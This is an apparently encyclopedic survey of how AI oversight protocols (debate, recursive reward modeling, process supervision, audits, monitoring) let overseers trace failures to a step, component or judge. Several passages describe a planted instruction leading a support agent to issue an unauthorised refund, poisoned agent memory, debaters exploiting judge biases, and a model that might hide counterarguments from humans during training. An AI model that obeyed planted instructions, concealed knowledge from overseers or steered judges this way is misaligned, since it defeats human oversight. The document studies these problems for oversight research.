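# Error attributability in AI oversight: how debate, recursive reward modeling, process supervision, audits and monitoring compare

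## What it means to attribute an error, and the five protocols compared

Error attributability is how well an oversight protocol, an arrangement by which people supervise AI systems, lets the overseers identify the step, component or judge that caused a failure. It has become a practical concern because AI systems now do long pieces of work. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text, can act as an agent that plans, uses tools such as a browser or a code editor, looks at the result and carries on, sometimes for dozens of steps and sometimes in a team with other agents. When the outcome is wrong, the overseers may have a complete record of the run and still not know which part of it to change.

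Debate, recursive reward modeling, process supervision, audits and monitoring are five families of protocol relevant to attributing errors. Their designers mostly had other aims, such as training honest models or catching dangerous behaviour, so their usefulness for attribution often has to be inferred from studies of something else.

### Detection, attribution and repair

Detection means learning that something went wrong, attribution means learning what caused it, and repair means fixing the cause. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives an example in which detecting a failure doesn't identify its cause. A customer-support agent reads a message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, issues it and sends the customer a confirmation. An overseer who notices the confirmation has detected the failure.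 The refund call did the damage, but the agent had decided on the refund one step earlier, so blocking only that call would leave the agent just as vulnerable to the next planted instruction.

*Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, uses the same separation in its task. A model receives the run up to the step where the error becomes visible on the screen, and must rewind to the step just before the agent left the best path to its goal. When several agents work together, an error's origin and its detection can be further apart. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one agent introduces a planning error, another acts reasonably on the corrupted state, and a third exposes the defect when a check finally runs, so blaming the third agent would confuse detecting the error with causing it.

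Cryptographers made this distinction earlier, for protocols such as electronic voting. A protocol is verifiable if observers can tell that a security goal failed. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) defines a protocol as accountable if it can always determine which parties caused the failure. *Accountability* (Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) proved that verifiability amounts to a restricted form of accountability.

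Künnemann and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that lets doctors open files they would not normally see, but only on a signed request. The log of signatures is then enough to identify who broke the rules. Attribution here depends on the protocol and very little on the investigator's skill, because nobody can cause a violation without leaving evidence. The analogy with AI is limited because a security protocol specifies in writing what each party should do, and most steps in a language model's work have no such specification.

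### A step, a component or a judge

A step is one action or one line of reasoning in a particular run. A component is a lasting part of the system, such as one agent in a team, a shared memory, or the reward signal that scores a model's performance during training. The distinction matters for repair because a faulty component will keep producing faulty steps. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a case in which people mistook poisoned shared memory for misalignment in the model itself, so retraining the model would not have fixed the problem.

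A judge is the person or model whose verdict decides whether an output is accepted or rewarded. A judge error is a wrong verdict, as distinct from a mistake in the work. The two can occur together without any visible failure. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) points out that automatic grading of mathematics by the final answer gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right number through incorrect reasoning. The grader makes a judge error by passing that solution.

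### The five protocols

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two models receive the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge, weaker than either debater, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below some enormous number. Her count for either the lower or the upper half of the range must also be false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice has to split that half again, and so on, until the dispute rests on whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The transcript then leads to one specific false claim. This works only if the debaters can find the false half each time, which isn't guaranteed. The transcript also follows only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument. And since Irving and colleagues saw no need to run the debate after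 training, a deployed model's answer may come with no transcript.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling. In plain reward modeling, a person evaluates outcomes, a reward model learns to predict those evaluations, and an agent trains to score well with the reward model. In the recursive version, agents from earlier rounds help the person evaluate the next, more capable agent. If that agent writes fantasy novels, the helpers might summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the character development. The person and the helpers check only finished outcomes, and only during training. The evidence left for tracing an error is the feedback, the reward model and, if the developers keep them, the helpers' reports. Leike and colleagues count it as an advantage that the reward model is separate from the agent, because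 developers can ask which of the two is misaligned. It is harder to trace a bad evaluation back through several generations of helpers, and Leike and colleagues left open whether one generation's mistakes grow in the next.

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of the work, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the result. Lightman and colleagues had people read a model's mathematics solutions line by line and mark each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first incorrect one. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and trained a process reward model to score steps. When a solution is wrong, both kinds of supervision show that it contains a mistake, but process supervision also shows where the first mistake is, so the data includes attribution. The labels don't cover later mistakes. The paper's main test measured how well the reward model picked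 correct solutions out of many candidates, which is only indirect evidence that it finds the wrong step.

An audit investigates a whole system, usually after training or after a failure, to find hidden faults and their causes. Some audits examine a model and conclude that it has a standing fault, which the auditors must still connect to any particular failure. Others examine an event. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system of the second kind for fleets of machines under AI command. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and any later change to the record leaves signs of tampering. After an accident, the software traces the citations backwards, re-runs the incident without the suspect command, and reports that command as a cause only if the risk of the accident falls. Each finding comes with a replay that others can check. The method fully clears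 innocent agents only when all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel.

Monitoring is the continuous review of a running system's actions or of its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. The reviewers may be people, other models or simple rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) for the Australian government, recommends logging every action, handoff and intermediate output under an identity specific to each running agent. Reviewers can use the logs to detect errors immediately, but can attribute them only afterwards, if at all. Reid and colleagues explain that attribution can fail because the record has gaps, because the decisive step is hard to pick out even in a complete record, or because the harm arose from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive.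 They add that a written chain of thought does not always match the strategy the model acts on.

### Two definitions of the faulty step

"The step that caused the failure" sounds precise until someone has to label one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, supplied the definition that most later work adopts or amends. Their dataset, Who&When, holds failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Write τ for a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step t, replace it with a correct action, leave everything before it alone, and adjust the later steps so that they are correct too. Call the new run τ(t). The mistake is decisive if the original run failed and the new one succeeds, and where several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts:

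t\* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0 }

The decisive error is therefore the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, chose differently for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the point of no return:

t† = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

Suppose a team of agents is preparing a market report. At step 2, a research agent invents a sales figure, which steps 3 and 4 put into a chart. At step 5, an agent responsible for checking the figures approves the report, and the system sends it to the client. The report would have been sound if the figure at step 2 had been true, so step 2 is the decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' definition. But the run could still have succeeded until step 5, because the checking agent might have caught the invented figure.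 Its approval removed the last chance to recover, so the fault is at step 5 under Chen and colleagues' definition.

They intend that result. If a later component is explicitly responsible for catching an error, the blame falls on the step where it misses the error. This matters for studying oversight because a judge is such a component. When a log includes the judge's verdict as a step, the choice of definition can decide whether a failure counts as bad work or as a judge error.

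The earliest step where a correction would have rescued the run is either the point of no return or a step before it. Just before the point of no return, some successful continuation still existed, so a better action at that step, followed by good actions, would have rescued the run.

The phrase about making the later steps correct may be too broad. For example, an agent might make a slip at step 1 that the next agent repairs, and an unrelated blunder at step 5 might then make the run fail. Taken literally, the phrase makes the harmless slip the decisive error, because the run succeeds if the slip and everything after it are corrected. Human annotators would be unlikely to read it that way. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) avoids this problem by letting the same agents continue under the same policies after the slip is corrected. The blunder then recurs and the run still fails, so the slip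 does not count as the decisive error.

The drawback is that somebody has to re-run the system or imagine doing so, and language models are random enough that one re-run proves little. Shah's method re-runs each step many times and measures how much the proportion of bad outcomes changes. It then locates the cause at the latest step where deciding again can still prevent the failure, which is more like the point of no return than the earliest mistake. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does not re-run the system. It uses a model to judge whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure, and fixed rules break ties in favour of the step that introduced an error over steps that merely executed, passed on or exposed it.

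*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that many failures have no single faulty step. For example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and marks the step where they started writing code, while another accepts the code and marks a later step. The study's expert annotators disagreed in up to about 60 percent of cases. Those who labelled Who&When were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their own first labels and reached consensus through discussion. Disagreement alone does not show that there is no right answer, because the counterfactual has one once the correct action is specified and the system can run again. But the objection does hold for deciding what the correct action is, since that depends on the strategy the analyst has in mind.

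### When either error would have been enough

Every definition so far changes one step and looks at the result. Suppose one agent in a factory sets an oven far too hot and another orders the wrong mixture, and either error alone would ruin the batch. Correcting only one of them still leaves the batch ruined, so neither is a cause under the simple counterfactual test, which counts an error as a cause only if the outcome would have been different without it. The definition in *Who Broke the System?* doesn't apply either, because it requires a single correction that would make the run succeed. *DCFA* (2026) falls back on the step whose correction reduces the failure most, but the two steps tie if the batch can only be good or bad.

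Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way out. Something can be a cause, on their account, if the outcome would depend on it after certain other changes. Its degree of responsibility is

1/(k+1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. For the oven k is 1: put the mixture right, and the temperature becomes critical. Each error gets one half. Their own illustration is an election. In a 6–5 win each winning vote is critical, k is 0 and the degree is 1. In an 11–0 win five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. The account also handles an error that another one overtakes. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, Suzy's degree is one half and Billy's is zero.

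Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent knew or should have known. If one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds live bullets and no marksman knows which, the man with that rifle has responsibility 1 and each of the ten has blame 1/10. The distinction is useful for judges because a judge who passes a flaw that nobody could have been expected to see has still made a judge error, but replacing the judge may not help.

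These degrees are not shares of anything. Eleven voters at 1/6 each add up to nearly two, and Du and Chen, whose audit software grades responsibility in this way, warn that the numbers need not sum to one. The Shapley value, from game theory, does divide a fixed total. Add the errors one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each raises the chance of failure when its turn comes. Both methods are easy to work out for small cases:

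| Case | Effect of correcting one alone | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two errors, each sufficient | none | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Two errors, harmful only together | prevents the failure | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Election won 11–0, each winning voter | none | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Election won 6–5, each winning voter | reverses the result | 1 | 1/6 |

The Shapley shares are the same in the first two rows, although an engineer needs two repairs in one case and only one in the other. The degree of responsibility is therefore more informative for fixing a system, while shares are better for splitting a bill. Instead of assigning numbers, Künnemann and colleagues list the smallest sets of parties whose misbehaviour would have been enough to cause the failure. The oven and the mixture form two separate sets, while a pair of conspirators forms one. These sets may be the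 clearest answer when they can be computed.

Shapley shares can also be used when outcomes depend on chance. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) give the example of two self-driving cars that meet at a snowy junction. Neither brakes, which makes a crash certain. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The probability of a crash would have been 0.12 if both had braked, 0.6 if only the second had, and 0.2 if only the first had. The first car's share is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64. The second car's share is the average of 0.2 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.6, which is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. The first car's share is larger because braking was more likely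 to stop it.

### Why locate the error, and why some would settle for less

The plainest reason to attribute an error is to know what to repair. A benchmark score can show that a system fails, but Zhang and colleagues complain that it doesn't show which component needs work. Attribution also helps an overseer decide whether to trust the judge. A judge who rejects a bad answer because of an incidental feature will probably accept the next bad answer that lacks it, and an overseer who sees only the verdicts cannot detect this problem. Lightman and colleagues have indirect evidence that this matters in training. With identical solutions, reward models learned more from a large process reward model's whole-solution verdicts than from final-answer checks. Lightman and colleagues think this is because the large model better handled right answers with wrong reasoning.

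Attribution also matters for accountability. Du and Chen observe that after an accident, the operator wants to know what to fix, the insurer wants to know what the loss should cost, and the vendor wants to know whether its part was at fault. Reid and colleagues add that finding the agent at fault is not enough, because someone must also connect it to a person or organisation that answers for it.

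There is a reasonable case for detecting errors without attributing them. Leike and colleagues see an advantage in reward modeling because the user only has to judge outcomes, while the learning algorithm determines which actions produced them. Feedback on individual actions, such as demonstrations, requires a user who already knows roughly how to do the task, which tends to keep the agent near the user's own level.

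Attribution also takes a lot of expert time. The three experts who labelled the 184 failures in Who&When spent about 84 hours in total, and the best automated method tested in that paper found the right step in only 14.2 percent of cases. A confident wrong answer may be worse than none, since it leads people to fix the wrong thing. Where harm is diffuse, Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which roles and owners will answer for a failure, so that someone is accountable even if no culprit has been found.

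Detecting an error without attributing it is probably enough when a run is easy to repeat and its failures are mostly bad luck, because the overseers can discard the run and start again. But starting again reproduces the error if the fault is in a component that will be reused, or in a judge whose verdicts are training other judges.

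## Proofs about debate: when a flaw can be found and when it cannot

Debate has the most developed theory of the five protocols. Its proofs give conditions under which a weak judge ends up rewarding the right answer. These proofs are about the verdict, so readers have to infer how much an overseer also learns about where an error is.

### Debate as a search for a flaw

The prime-counting debate halved the disputed range each round. The same search works for any argument in which Alice supports each disputed claim with subclaims that together imply it. If a claim is false, at least one of its subclaims is also false, and Bob can pick that one. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and the argument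 narrows until they disagree about one inference the judge can follow.

Suppose every claim splits into four subclaims and the debate lasts five rounds. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible end points, but Bob makes only five choices and the judge checks only one end point. If one subclaim in each set of four is false and Bob always recognises it, he reaches a false end point every time. If he guesses, he reaches one with probability (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024. Checking one end point instead of all 1,024 therefore works reliably only if Bob can tell which subclaim is false.

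Irving and colleagues proved how far this can go with perfect debaters. Their judge works in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. With a debate of polynomially many turns, such a judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The answer is yes exactly when

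∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

where q is the question, H is the judge and the x's are the turns. In words, Alice has an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further answer, and so on until the judge agrees with her. PSPACE includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. The theorem assumes optimal play, so both debaters need unlimited computing power and must always make the best move. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

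The flaw's location is most explicit in a variant called cross-examination. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, have Alice write down every intermediate value of a computation. Bob either accepts her work or points to one value that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed value and its two inputs. For a computation with s elementary steps, that takes

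log₂ s + 3

bits, or 13 bits for 1,024 steps. The judge's share of the work is tiny, but Alice has to write out the whole computation and Bob has to find the error in it. This proof also gives both debaters unlimited power.

A successful debate of either kind leaves a record of a false step, though not necessarily the decisive one. Bob wins by naming any flaw the judge will confirm, so if an argument has three flaws, the record may include only one, and fixing that one may leave the conclusion wrong.

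The flaw may also lie in Alice's argument rather than in the work she is defending. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a flaw in the argument is also a flaw in the work. One model writes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, the writer traces the function, and the reviewer disputes a call to a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can check the version quickly, and if the reviewer is right, the debate has found a fault in the code. But if Alice reached her answer by other means and composed the argument afterwards, a false step in the argument may have nothing to do with how the answer went wrong.

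Optimal play also requires Bob to say what he finds. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that debate training has made a system safe. They worry that a model might avoid good counterarguments during training because it doesn't want humans to know about them, and they don't yet know how to rule this out.

### Obfuscated arguments

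A debater with limited computing power may be certain that an argument has a flaw but unable to find it. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with her example of prime numbers.

A fast test can show that a number has factors without revealing any of them. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the remainder does not identify the factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and runs quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits.

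Now suppose Alice claims an enormous number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers below it into four ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the fast test, so he knows that at least one of the four statements is false. But choosing a false range round after round would amount to factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. Alice can't find the false range either, but she can make her argument without knowing which one it is.

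Bob has detected the error but can't attribute it, which isn't enough to win under the original rules. A dishonest Bob could also claim that a sound argument has a flaw he can't locate. Checking one end point at random hardly helps the judge tell the two cases apart. If one end point in 1,024 is false, the check has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it, and a sound argument always passes. The problem also arises outside number theory. Buhl and colleagues note that experiments with human debaters ran into it.

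One response is to make Alice write out her full argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. To achieve this, the debaters give up recursion and produce the full argument in a form that a human could judge. In the code example, the writer would have to document how and why every piece of code works and answer every plausible objection in advance. Any flaw is then in the written argument, where Bob can look for it. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human-readable version can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

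### Prover-estimator debate

The prover-estimator protocol, which first appeared in 2025, is still recursive, but Bob estimates probabilities instead of having to find the flaw. Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice states her answer to a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
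3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims, which covers how likely each one is and how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from Bob's distribution marks each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule combines these into a result for the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction that she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers.
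5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate moves down to it. In the last round, a human's answer replaces the random draw.

With k rounds left to go, Alice's reward is

ρ⁻ᵏ × a × (result − p)

where p is Bob's earlier probability, a is +1 if she called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 otherwise, and ρ is a number that limits how delicate her arguments may be. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. Alice also gets a small opening reward, which is larger on average when her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

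The tree with 1,024 end points shows how this defeats an obfuscated argument. Suppose that exactly one end point is false and neither debater has any idea which. Bob says the main claim is certainly false and each of its four subclaims has a 1/4 chance of being the false one. In the next round he says 1/16 for each, and so on down to 1/1,024. His estimates agree from one round to the next, so on average Alice can't profit from differences between them. At the end point she can bet that Bob was too doubtful. She then wins 1/1,024 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024 in the remaining case, so her lie earns her nothing on average.

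The protocol therefore protects the verdict but does not restore the ability to locate the flaw. In 1,023 of those 1,024 debates, the claim that reaches the human is true, and the record contains no error to correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that Bob "only needs to express reasonable uncertainty" about where a mistake might be.

An error by Bob can still be found from the record. If Alice is honest and Bob doubts a true claim, in each round she picks the subclaim where his estimate is furthest from the truth. Either he keeps doubting until the human contradicts him, or he gives an accurate estimate that contradicts his earlier one. Because the stakes grow, his loss in either case outweighs whatever he gained before.

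An honest Alice can rely on this only if her argument is stable. A step is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of flipping from its true answer to the wrong one, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, however the flips are arranged. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug are favourable, a quarter of those, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to flip to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all q of its subclaims to be true, one flip is enough to change it, so ρ is q. Bob could then be completely wrong about the conclusion while being wrong by only 1/q about each subclaim. The 2026 revision corrects this definition because a mistake in the earlier version caused an error in the main theorem.

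Under the theorem, an honest Alice earns an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a debate of d rounds, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. The theorem also limits what she can earn, whether or not her argument is stable. For any strategy she adopts, there is a Bob, with computing power comparable to hers, who limits her average reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly. If only unstable arguments are available, an honest Alice may lose, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't cause it to accept false answers.

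There are three reasons for caution. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show that any particular verdict is right. The bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims but impractically large for 99. And the proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him.

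### Finding the flaw by sampling

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows how debate can again locate a flaw when the argument is stable. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random, with carefully chosen odds, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

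To set the odds, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ. Call a set of subclaims critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob looks for the smallest total weight that satisfies

Σ tᵢ ≥ 1, summed over each critical set

This smallest total is the ρ of the stability condition, and Bob picks each subclaim with probability tᵢ/ρ. To set these probabilities, he needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which answers are false. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she answered falsely must form a critical set, because correcting all of them would correct the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, he reaches a false end point with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

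The cost varies enormously with the shape of the argument:

| How the subclaims combine | ρ | End points after five rounds | Average debates to catch a lie, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 must be true | 4 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 9.5 billion | 9.5 billion |
| Majority of 99, Alice says 50 are true | 50 | 9.5 billion | 312.5 million |
| Majority of 99, Alice says 66 are true | 3.9 | 9.5 billion | 882 |

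When Bob does catch a lie, the record ends at a specific claim that Alice got wrong. Unlike the prover-estimator result, the guarantee covers each individual question, and Bob's method works against any strategy Alice might use.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it learns about the end points only by asking the human. To be right at least 90 percent of the time, a checker must ask at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions. In the first row of the table, that is at least 820 of the 1,024 end points, which saves very little. The proof assumes that every end point poses a different question and that Bob has no knowledge of his own about the answers. Li and colleagues leave open whether a Bob who can solve the same problems as Alice could beat the limit.

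The claim that Bob finds is often a poor candidate for the decisive error. Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support her when only 49 do. Finding one of the 17 misreported papers shows that she answered falsely, but correcting it still leaves her with a majority of 65. Each misreported paper has a degree of responsibility of 1/17 on Chockler and Halpern's account, because 16 others would have to be corrected before correcting that one removed her majority. When all the subclaims must be true, a single false one can be decisive, but finding it may require searching nearly the whole tree. This follows partly from the mathematics, since ρ cannot be smaller than the number of subclaims that could each overturn the conclusion alone.

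### When the human is wrong

All these results assume that the human answers the final question correctly, or at least that their answer defines the truth. If the human can be wrong, recursive debate looks promising for tracing the judge's errors. The human judges one small claim, and fixed rules determine the verdict from that ruling. After a wrong verdict, overseers could put the same claim to other people with more time or better tools. If they overturn the ruling, the judge made the error. If they uphold it, a debater probably led the debate down the wrong branch. A judge who reads a long, free-form debate and names a winner leaves no single ruling to test. This advantage is inferred from the structure of debate and isn't covered by the proofs. It is also weaker in prover-estimator debate, where the human's ruling settles only the last of several bets.

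Buhl and colleagues describe two complications. The first is that the judge in their plan is a model trained to imitate people, so a wrong ruling could come from the people or from the imitation. Overseers could tell which by asking the people directly. The second is harder to fix. Alice might use a word in one sense in one subclaim and another sense elsewhere, so that every end point is true but the argument as a whole is invalid. The human then makes no wrong ruling that overseers could trace the error to. Buhl and colleagues say that cross-examination avoids this failure but prover-estimator debate does not.

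They expect random human errors to average out during training, but worry about systematic ones. Suppose five judges each make independent mistakes on 20 percent of questions. A majority vote is wrong only about 6 percent of the time, and putting a disputed ruling to new judges will usually expose the mistake. If all five are wrong about the same 20 percent, the vote is still wrong 20 percent of the time, and asking again produces the same wrong answer. Training can make this worse, because a debater who wins on those questions learns to steer debates towards them. Irving and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2018 about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by prior beliefs instead of its logic. They suggested majority votes, better selection of judges and training, but a vote can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

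Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found evidence of such a bias. They asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, they had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the evidence. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They applied it equally to the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect.

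The effect on a real debate could be smaller. Liu and colleagues discarded rewrites that swayed none of six AI judges, used only four stories, and left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not object to the jargon or the fallacy. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers could attribute the overall shift to the rewritten speeches because they had versions of the same debate to compare, which an overseer with one wrong verdict would not have.

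In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposed a partial remedy. It assumes that humans are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, although nobody knows which. Bob may choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the human's answers to them with whatever he likes. If ε is 1 percent, Alice needs an argument that holds no matter which 1 percent of the human answers Bob changes. If both have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when such an argument exists.

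Bob has to choose his set consistently, so UK AISI suggests freezing a copy of him, nicknamed Cliff, before the debate begins. Cliff says which questions to reject, and the overseers test him on random questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance.

It also isn't clear which questions the 1 percent refers to. People might be wrong about 1 percent of ordinary questions but nearly all of the strange questions that trained debaters put to them. Overseers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people are rarely wrong about those. A commenter on the proposal objected that the questions that matter to any one debate may be a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could overrule every one of them and defeat an honest Alice. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing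 the true answers. One reply was that larger teams of experts could check some of the answers. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress, and then lower it a little.

Even if these problems have solutions, the remedy would make a verdict in Alice's favour safe against a small number of human mistakes without showing where they were. Prover-estimator debate handles obfuscated arguments in roughly the same way. Cliff's list of rejected questions might suggest where experts should look, but it would be weak evidence of error, because Bob gains from overruling correct answers as well as wrong ones.

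## Proofs about learning: whether the faulty step must be known

Prover-estimator debate can protect a verdict without locating the flaw in an argument. Training raises the similar question of whether developers can correct a system when they know only that it failed. One recent theorem suggests that they can, given the right data, but another suggests that they can't once the work is long enough.

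### The credit assignment problem

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times and changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses each action, to earn more reward. The reward often arrives only at the end of a long series of choices. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) explains that nobody tells the learner which choice deserves the credit or the blame, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

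Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, write process and outcome supervision as two kinds of record. Let s be the situation at each step, a the action and r the reward, in an attempt with h steps. Under process supervision, the record is:

(s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, sₕ, aₕ, rₕ)

Under outcome supervision, one total, R, replaces the step rewards:

(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₕ, aₕ, R), where R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₕ

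In mathematics the outcome is often just a pass or a fail. If r is 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one, and one invalid step ruins the result, then the outcome is a product instead of a sum:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₕ

Suppose a task has 30 steps, each valid with probability 0.9 independently of the others, and an attempt succeeds exactly when all 30 are valid. The probability of success is then 0.9³⁰ = 0.042. Before seeing the result, an overseer would give any particular step a 10 percent chance of being invalid. After a failure, that chance rises only to 0.1/0.958, or 10.4 percent, so the overseer learns almost nothing about that step. A success would show that all 30 steps were valid, but only about one attempt in 24 succeeds.

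### When totals are enough

A learner can infer little about individual steps from one total, but it can infer a lot from many totals if its attempts combine the steps in different ways. For example, a shopper who pays 5 for apples and bread, 4 for apples and milk, and 3 for bread and milk can work out that the apples cost 3, the bread 2 and the milk 1.

Jia and colleagues turned this into a method for learning from past attempts. The learner has a list of candidate reward functions, each of which assigns a reward to every action in every situation. It picks the one whose step rewards, summed over each attempt, best match the recorded totals, and uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then train on the completed data.

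They proved that if the true reward function is on the list, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate of any policy's average total is wrong by at most

constant × √(h³ × C × ln(M/δ) / n)

where n is the number of attempts, M is the number of candidates and C measures data coverage. To find C, take each action in each situation, and divide how often the new policy would take it by how often the policy that produced the data took it. C is the largest of these ratios. If C stays the same, a task with twice as many steps needs at most eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee. That is a real cost, but it is polynomial, not exponential.

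The guarantee depends on the data covering single actions, not whole attempts. Suppose a task has 30 steps with two possible actions at each, and earlier choices don't affect the situation at the next step. The old policy chose each action by tossing a coin, and the new one always takes the first action. The new policy takes that action twice as often as the old one did, so C is 2. But the old policy would have produced the new policy's exact sequence only once in 2³⁰ attempts on average. An analysis that required the data to cover whole attempts would therefore put the ratio at about a billion.

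Errors in the estimated rewards could cancel within an attempt. If an estimate is 0.2 too high for the first half and 0.2 too low for the second, the total is still right. The proof limits when this can go undetected by using the Markov property, which means that what follows a given situation doesn't depend on how the attempt got there. Suppose two openings lead to the same situation, with errors of +0.2 and −0.2, and two endings follow it, with errors of −0.2 and +0.2. Either ending can follow either opening, so the errors in the total are 0, +0.4, −0.4 and 0. Half of the combinations have the wrong total, so fitting the totals exposes the mistake. Errors can go undetected only if they are nearly the same for every opening and nearly the opposite for every ending.

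This argument works for any situation that appears often enough in the data. Situations that are rare in the data are also fairly rare under the new policy, because C limits how much more often the policy can reach them. Jia and colleagues can therefore follow the new policy through the task without the ratio multiplying at each step. This lets them show that the totals are about right, although the individual step rewards may still be wrong.

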